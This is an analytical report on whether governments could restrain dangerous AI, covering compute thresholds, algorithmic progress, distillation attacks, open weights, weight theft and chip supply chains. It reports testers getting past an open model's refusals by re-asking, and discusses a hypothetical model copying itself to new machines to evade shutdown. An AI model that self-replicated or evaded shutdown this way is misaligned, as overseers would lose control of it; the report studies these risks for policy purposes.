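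DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model from September 2025, took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, someone would have trained a model with about the same score using 1.9×10^23 FLOP, which is roughly what 16 H100s can do in a year. His critic predicted 3×10^23 FLOP.

The catch-up rate measures how fast people reach capabilities that somebody else has already reached. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a model called BERT with 3 per cent of its training compute, but it could not have existed without BERT. If nobody has built a dangerous AI, a small builder has none to distil and would have to make the advances that the frontier developers had stopped making, probably at a slower rate. If a dangerous model already existed and outsiders could use it, the faster catch-up rate would be the right one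 for judging how long a ban could last, since a ban has to stop followers as well as leaders.

Ho's best guess for all training, including the stages after pretraining, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

### Gains that only large builders get

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the improvements in a small modern language model with older methods and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested made the model only about 8 times more efficient than one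 built with the methods of 2012, and including published estimates for those they could not test brought the total to less than 100 times. The study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a gain of 22,000 times over the same period.

The missing gains appear to depend on scale. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which soon replaced an older design called the LSTM and has been used in nearly all language models since. When Gundlach and his team trained both designs at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, from 8-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower error that took more compute to reach. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023, which the team put at about 10^22 FLOP, gives a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and amount of data adds another factor of 3.7, again mostly at large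 scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains the team could explain.

Much of the apparently steady progress from many inventions may therefore come from just two, whose benefits grew as training runs got bigger. However, the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out data and everything that happens after pretraining.

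Ho thinks better data explains a large part of the rest. If training had become 10 times more efficient each year, it would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems implausible given how similar the two designs are. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to text that other models had generated for training. Anyone can use a better dataset once it is public, although its benefits may also depend on scale.

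Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* draws evidence about small models from a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100s. From GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026, the compute needed to reach that error fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year with the training data held fixed, or about 2.2 with better data included. Some of the contestants' tricks work only at that size, so even 1.6 may slightly overstate general progress.

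Gundlach and his co-authors infer that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips over the same decade. But one H100 can perform 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 2×10^23 FLOP, more than ten times as many as the largest training run in the extrapolation. A builder with 16 chips would therefore get the transformer's full measured advantage. They would miss later methods that help only in much larger runs, so they should progress more slowly than developers at the frontier, but probably faster than in the contest.

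### How long a compute limit would last

Suppose that a dangerous AI takes R FLOP to train today, that the largest run a builder could carry out unnoticed is C FLOP, and that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the requirement is R/g^t. The limit stops working when this has fallen to C:

R/g^t = C

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the number of years the limit lasts:

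t = ln(R/C) / ln(g)

In this example, R is 5×10^26 operations, the size of the Grok 4 run, and C is 2×10^23, the most that 16 H100-equivalents can do in a year at 40 per cent of their peak. The treaty proposed by Scher and his co-authors would let people keep that many chips unmonitored. R/C is 2,500, and its natural logarithm is 7.8. The limit would last 19 years at g = 1.5, 7 years at g = 3 and 2 years at g = 60. The table also covers a lower and a higher requirement.

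| Fall in required compute per year (g) | Years if R = 10^26 | Years if R = 5×10^26 | Years if R = 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 19 | 27 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The result depends much more on g than on R. At g = 10, a 100-fold error in R changes the answer by only two years. At R = 5×10^26, changing g from 1.5 to 10 changes it by sixteen years. Lowering the permitted number of chips from 16 to 8 halves C, which at g = 10 adds only ln(2)/ln(10) years, or less than four months.

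The formula treats C as fixed, which is reasonable if the law limits the total speed of the chips. If money limits the builder instead, C grows as chips get cheaper. Computing power per dollar has recently grown by a factor of about 1.3 each year, and at that rate the duration at g = 3 falls from 7.1 years to 5.7. The formula gives the date when the builder could start, so a run that takes a year would finish a year after that date.

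Nobody knows R, and Grok 4 is only a stand-in. If a dangerous AI takes less compute than Grok 4 did, the limit fails sooner. The builder also needs data, skill and many trial runs, all of which add time. The compute needed also falls unevenly. One discovery like the transformer could remove several years of protection at once, while a decade of small improvements might remove less than expected from the average rate.

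The largest omission is that g depends on policy. The estimates come from years in which thousands of researchers had more compute every year and published much of what they found. A government that restricted both compute and publication might lower g, but each year at g = 10 before the restrictions would cut R tenfold. If the restrictions then held g to 1.5, that one year would shorten the later protection by ln(10)/ln(1.5), or about 5.7 years. This is a stronger reason to act early than the general observation that AI gets harder to stop, but it applies only if the restrictions can lower g that far.

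### How much compute new methods take

One way to lower g would be to limit the compute available to researchers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much this would slow them down. Peter Barnett, who also works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the combined speed of the chips used. He then estimated how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

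About half of the 36 innovations could still have been developed under a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s. Nine needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without training a whole model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

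The formula gives a rough estimate of the delay from losing half of the innovations. If the lost half had produced half of the gains on a logarithmic scale, g would fall to its square root, for instance from 10 to 3.2. Every duration in the table would then double, which would be a useful delay but far short of a halt.

However, the most valuable innovation, the transformer, took little compute to develop. Gundlach estimates that it accounts for 72 per cent of the efficiency gains up to 2023. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's, so they would have stayed below both caps.

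Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, comes to a different conclusion. It reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions. Both findings can be right, because it may take much more compute to discover that a method matters than to invent it. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, says many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Under a cap on compute, researchers would still have plenty of ideas but would find it harder to tell which ones worked.

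The innovations Barnett studied took more compute than his figures show, because papers rarely report failed experiments and later teams often did the large-scale checks. Researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to save it, though, and under a cap they would use less by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones earlier. Barnett also left out the secret methods of closed developers and everything after pretraining.

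The compute used to develop new methods has also grown, by a factor of 2.5 a year if we exclude innovations that needed hardly any. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be about 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Compute caps well below that level might then slow research substantially, although some of the growth probably reflects what researchers could afford rather than what they needed.

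Limiting research without limiting compute could also fail, because developers could keep getting more out of existing methods by using them in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as moderate evidence that such a policy would be ineffective.

### AI that does the research

The past estimates of g come from a time when people did nearly all the research. That is changing at the companies with the strongest models. In September 2026, Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern",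 which it describes as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed people to intervene.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises similar evidence from a study of the people who write Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They completed a very demanding piece of code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8 per cent a year later.

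Most of these figures describe how much of the work AI does, and none of them measures g. A company can hand over a quarter of its work to AI without making discoveries any faster. METR's estimate that Anthropic develops AI about twice as fast as a year earlier is more relevant, though it covers more than training efficiency. If algorithmic progress doubled in speed, two years' worth would happen in one, so g would be squared. A g of 10 would become 100, and the 3.4 years in the table would become 1.7.

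Progress could also speed itself up. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Once AI does the research, higher efficiency lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so the rate of research grows with efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if r is greater than 1, even without new chips, and more time if r is less than 1.

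Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. According to Ho, many of them are based on efficiency improving by a factor of 3 a year, and replacing this with his guess of 10 would raise r considerably. But they also include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from research, and correcting that would lower r. He thinks the second problem matters more and leans towards expecting compute to hold the process back. Even so, he gives about a 15 per cent chance of automated research improving efficiency 100,000-fold in a year, which would be enough to eliminate every margin in the table.

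Phil Trammell describes a different obstacle in a report that Epoch also summarises. Even millions of automated researchers have to divide up the work, coordinate and combine their results, and some research has to be done one step at a time.

These obstacles also matter for a prohibition. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, which needs only a few chips. Restrictions on human researchers would then achieve much less. Nobody has settled whether large experiments would still be necessary. If they are, someone with a handful of chips could have the model work on research around the clock but couldn't find out which of its ideas work at scale. If small experiments and careful reasoning are enough, g could rise sharply even for small builders.

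### Training over the internet

Most large training runs take place in one data centre, or in a few linked by very fast connections, because the chips constantly exchange data. In the standard method, each group of chips works on a different batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results before taking the next step. An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for them to do this thousands of times an hour.

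In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a way for groups to exchange much less data during training. Each group trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps without exchanging data. The groups then average their changes, use the result to update a shared model, and start again from that model. In a test with eight groups, this worked as well as the standard method and sent 500 times less data.

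In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines across three continents. The following year it trained INTELLECT-2 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. Reinforcement learning works well over slow connections because distant machines can spend most of their time generating attempts and only occasionally need new weights. But INTELLECT-2 began as an existing open-weight model from Alibaba, so Prime Intellect did not have to do the expensive pretraining over the internet.

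These projects remain a long way from the frontier. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That took about 6×10^22 FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token. 16 H100s in one room could do the same run in under four months, while Grok 4 took more than 8,000 times as much compute. Scaling up would require many more chips and would make slow connections and machine failures harder to manage. As such methods become more efficient, a compute limit can depend less on large training runs happening in one place.

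## Can know-how and trained models be kept from spreading?

Someone who lacks the chips, money or skill to develop a dangerous AI may be able to use the work of those who have them. They can read how others built a strong model, hire people who worked on it, train their own model on its answers, or download or steal its weights. With papers and experienced staff they still have to carry out a training run, while with the weights they only need enough chips to run the finished model.

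### Papers and code

Once researchers publish a method, nobody can take it back, so secrecy protects only unpublished methods. The leading companies keep many of their best methods secret, but they still publish some that would weaken a limit on compute. Barnett points to recent papers from frontier companies and smaller groups on training models across distant machines.

Keeping the details secret also has limited use, because rivals learn from a product's release that it can be built. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before it answers, several other developers built similar models within months,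 some with several times less training compute.

Copying still takes time and chips. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run. The rival would move ahead in the meantime. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out for themselves what works, despite what they can copy. A law against publishing new methods, or against the research itself, would make this take longer, but methods already published would remain available.

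### Staff who change employers

When researchers change jobs, they take with them much of the know-how that their papers leave out. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, for example. Others move from smaller companies to the richest ones, which at present probably gain more than they lose. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

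High pay works only while the leading companies want to employ these people. If governments halted frontier development, many of the best researchers would need new work, and a country outside the agreement could offer it. Barnett suggests that governments keep track of these researchers and interview them regularly, but warns that this would fail if the researchers moved to states that refused to cooperate. But few people can advance the frontier, so a government could not easily recruit many of them for a secret project unnoticed.

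### Distillation

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. To distil a rival's model, a developer needs its answers to a very large number of prompts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

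Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In September, three American security agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. China's government called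 the agencies' claims "unfounded accusations" and said that the whole industry uses the technique, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

Large-scale distillation probably took place. Several companies and agencies report it, and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers. However, the accusers compete with the accused or want tighter controls on them, and no outsider has published the underlying records. The practice also extends beyond Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines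 used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

One test of how much distillers gain comes from DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models. On a mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a smaller model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broadly capable model several times over, though probably not tenfold. The distiller also needs a strong model to start from. In The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?*, Charles O'Neill, whose company sells access to Chinese models, says the claim that all their capabilities come from Anthropic "is not as true as people say it is".

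A company can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, hiding the model's reasoning and closing suspicious accounts. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. That cut would leave between 1 and 10 billion tokens, which may still be enough. Distillers can also buy records of conversations that legitimate customers had with the model, or turn to a company with weaker defences, as DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly did when they switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The report of this switch relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for it.

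A developer could prevent almost all distillation by outsiders by selling access to its model only to a few trusted customers, or to no one. It would lose most of the revenue that pays for training, so few companies will do this voluntarily. Such a restriction would still be a reasonable minimum for a model that could help to build a dangerous AI. Some companies do accept a disadvantage when less is at stake. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance reportedly forbade his researchers to distil rival models and accepted slower progress.

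### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away the result of the whole training run. It can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone who has the weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused. The testers got round this by asking again a few times, as they report in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

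Open-weight models are now good enough for much ordinary work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The ranking overstates their share of all AI use, since most Claude users, for example, probably do not go through OpenRouter.

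Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI (a US government centre that tests AI models) have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Published October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 |
| AISI | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
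| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (2026) | 6 to 7 |

AISI's figures suggest that the gap is narrowing, but Epoch AI's later result for hacking does not clearly support this, and the two organisations use different tests. The gap also depends on how much the leading models have just improved. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, while R1 appeared only four months after the first version of o1, though R1 did not fully catch up. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

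If a company built a dangerous AI tomorrow and other developers carried on as they do now, somebody might publish a similar model about six months later. Defenders could use that time to fix vulnerable software, but it is very little time to negotiate a treaty. The gap would stay this short only while the followers can afford large training runs and choose to give away the resulting models.

This channel is technically the easiest to close, because a developer only has to keep the model's weights private. Companies have changed their minds about publishing in both directions. Mark Zuckerberg called open source "the path forward" for AI in 2024, but Meta has since moved towards closed models. Epoch AI sees signs of the same shift at Alibaba, while Baidu opened its models after the success of R1. Most of the companies that publish the strongest open models are Chinese, so a ban on publishing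 dangerous models would need China's support, which may be hard to get. The commentators in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* read a recent speech by Xi Jinping as a strong statement in favour of keeping AI open.

### Theft

A developer that keeps its weights private has to guard them from theft. Barnett puts the size of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could transmit it in a little over two hours, or less if the weights are compressed. A thief might also recover weights from a chip by measuring its power use or the radiation it gives off. A company can restrict how many people have access and how fast data leaves the building, but researchers need to copy and change the weights, so strict security slows their work.

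In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, concluded that no leading AI company was close to being able to protect its weights from the most capable states. The companies reveal little about their defences, so outsiders cannot tell how much has changed since. At the start of 2026 there was no public report of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a competent spy would leave no sign and the victim might not announce the theft. Weights can also leak when a company shares them with people it trusts. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

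Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids the other obstacles to building one. The thief does not need the victim's data, staff or training methods, and can train the model further with far less compute than it took to build.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025, shows how these channels work together. R1 is based on an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek said in its technical report on V3 that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

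DeepSeek's report said that the sum of roughly $6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. The sum also left out salaries and the purchase of the hardware, yet commentators treated it as the price of catching up with OpenAI. The run's 2,048 chips would have cost about $64 million at the 2025 price of an H100. Epoch AI calls many claims about how cheap R1 was overstated. Still, it estimates that R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and that o1 took perhaps ten times as much, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

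DeepSeek learned a lot from others. It built on published work, and o1 had already shown that reasoning models were worth building. OpenAI also accused it of distillation. Distillation may have played a smaller role than the headlines suggest, since DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted. But in some of those exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes good training material for a reasoning model. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models.

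DeepSeek also invented methods of its own, including a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. It published them along with the weights, and rivals quickly used them. Willison (2025) quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that some Chinese companies began developing large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many got close to the best open models within six months.

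In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, which took about 4.2×10^24 FLOP to train and scored 146 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Grok 4, released five months earlier, scored 147 and took about 120 times as much compute. Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, however, so this comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. GPT-5 is a more demanding comparison because it scored 150 with about 16 times V3.2's compute, though that compute estimate is speculative.

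DeepSeek is no longer the clear leader among open-weight developers. AISI found that V4-Pro, DeepSeek's 2026 model, matched a five-month-old Claude model on short hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did not get as far as a weaker Claude model released seven months before it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better on both tests. But V4-Pro is much cheaper to run. At DeepSeek's advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $1.19, compared with roughly $85 for the Claude models.

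### Containing a model that already exists

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, as Barnett notes, but anyone can then run it on a single cluster of a few chips. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, enough for one of today's largest open models. A cluster much too small to train a frontier model quickly can therefore run one, and inspectors would have no reason to look at it.

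Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to find and monitor many more machines, and the lower limit would only help for a while. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier models within a year or less. These small models are newer than the larger ones they match, so continued research brings dangerous abilities to ordinary hardware.

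A small cluster can run only one or a few copies of a large model, while the original developer can run many thousands. Somebody who needed a huge automated workforce to cause harm would still need a large data centre. But this limit offers little protection against dangers that take little inference, such as a serious cyberattack at V4-Pro's prices or a design for a weapon.

Deleting the model does not solve the problem either, because nobody else can check that every copy is gone. During training, developers repeatedly save the weights in case a machine fails, and they keep several copies on different chips at once. Even a perfect record of the training run could not rule out a hidden copy, and the developer is better placed than any outside thief to make one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove the deletion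 to a rival, so the rival would have a reason to keep its own model.

Preventing a dangerous model from being trained is far easier than containing it afterwards. Barnett concludes that once somebody has trained one, other states would at least have to monitor all the developer's inference and watch for attempts to smuggle the weights out, and that even this might come too late. If the model could copy itself to new machines and obtain computing power without human help, shutting it down could be extraordinarily difficult. He cites a RAND report that considered disabling the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and notes that even these measures might fail.

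### What imitators still lack

A good deal of evidence suggests that imitation is harder than it looks. Training a strong model requires judgement about data and experiments that people mostly learn from experience. Distillation does not replace reinforcement learning, which requires developers to build many practice tasks and ways to score them. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation can make up for a gap that large. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

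The record of the past two years suggests that these obstacles usually delay a well-funded imitator by months rather than years, and delay everyone else longer. None of the close followers is a small group starting from nothing. Z.ai, for example, has released models since 2021, and CAISI gives its market value in July 2026 as $65 billion. Many organisations that could afford a training run of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP could not currently carry it out well. Lack of skill may therefore substantially reduce the number of potential builders a government has to watch.

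It would be unwise to depend on a shortage of skilled people for long. Skills spread as more people acquire them, and AI systems can already do some of the work that used to require an experienced engineer. The shortage also does nothing to stop someone who has a model's weights, since running a model takes much less expertise than training one.

### The closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain frontier AI if they came to see it as unacceptably dangerous. He lists fifteen ways they could lose that ability, sorted into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

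| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production | Evasion of chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new methods and longer reasoning | Training across many small clusters; failure of limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate alone | | |
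| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; changes in world politics | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

All three entries for dangerous models are in the first column, because nobody can take back a file that others may have copied. The political obstacles are easier to reverse, since leaders can change their minds. The groups also affect one another. If governments lose track of many chips, each improvement in algorithms does more harm, because it can be used on more unmonitored machines.

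The ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements. Action can still help even where the rating is "almost impossible to reverse". For instance, governments could slow future algorithmic progress, even though nobody can undo past progress. A single entry can also cover very different cases. A dangerous model that one company keeps secure is much easier to deal with than one that thousands of people have downloaded.

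Barnett finds no clear sign that would warn governments before the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or reliably test whether it could start a chain of improvements leading to something catastrophic. A government that waits for proof may get it only after the dangerous model exists. He therefore recommends acting early, with steps well short of a halt: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, and requiring AI companies to report what their models can do.

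An invisible threshold would justify early action at any time, including in 2020, so it doesn't help a government decide when to accept the much greater sacrifice of stopping development. The argument is more persuasive for the steps Barnett recommends, because they demand much less than a halt and a government can abandon them if the danger turns out to be smaller than he fears. The threshold's invisibility also weakens any claim that it has already been passed. The open-weight models of 2026 cannot be recalled, but none of them has yet caused a catastrophe, and it is still unknown how much they could help someone build a more dangerous successor.

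## Can the supply of AI chips be controlled?

A new AI chip passes through a handful of companies on its way to a data centre, and at some steps only one company in the world can do the work. A government with power over such a company can influence who gets new chips. The United States has used this power against China since October 2022, in the only large attempt so far to deny a country AI hardware.

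### From lithography machine to data centre

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers, a process known as lithography. The finest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in demanding production. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, which gives lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, usually with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12. A factory without EUV can still make finer circuits by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, but each extra exposure takes time and ruins some of the chips.

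Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), one costs about $250 million and weighs 180 tons. It fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, heating the tin to 200,000 degrees Celsius so that it gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors. The German company Zeiss supplies the mirrors, which take months to make.

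TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. A rival could buy the same machines, but a wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and manufacturers learn to keep errors rare mainly by making many wafers. Even Intel, which used to lead the industry, was about three years late with one generation of its processors.

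TSMC also packages many of the chips, mounting each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory that can supply data as fast as the processor needs it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. They stack thin memory chips and connect them with thousands of vertical wires, and one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. Even Samsung, long the largest maker of ordinary memory, needed more than a year to get Nvidia's approval for one generation of its stacks.

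Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Design is the easiest step of chip production to copy, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei all have their own AI chips. But all of these companies depend on other companies' factories. Finished chips go to server makers, then to cloud companies and other buyers, who can resell them or rent them out.

No single government controls the whole supply chain, so the United States needs partners. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI in general.) The other nine are the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and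 the United Arab Emirates. Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan, where Zeiss, ASML and TSMC are based, were not among the signatories, though Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) says that American officials expected Germany and the Netherlands to sign a week later.

The text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), declares a "common understanding" of what needs protection and sets up working groups. According to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*, the signatories also agreed to draw up a joint list of critical technologies. That list could make later controls easier to coordinate, but it falls far short of a joint ban.

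### How long copying takes

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with the technology came out in 2019. Reuters reports that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a Chinese prototype in early 2025. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip at the time of the report. The government is aiming for working chips in 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

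If they are right, China will have needed about eleven years from the start of its recruitment drive in 2019, while ASML took eighteen to get from prototype to product. Former ASML engineers built the machine, some working under false names, and Reuters's sources say that copying ASML's machine would have been nearly impossible without them. The project also took parts from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries. Its main weakness is the optics, because the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors as good as Zeiss's. Producing a working chip would also not be enough, since a factory needs machines that run reliably all day.

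The light source is another problem. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's early demonstration machines had light sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and a later series began with 125 to 150 watts, which was still too little for mass production. The start-up appears to measure its light before the mirrors collect it, so the true gap with ASML is probably wider. It expects to have a product in three to five years.

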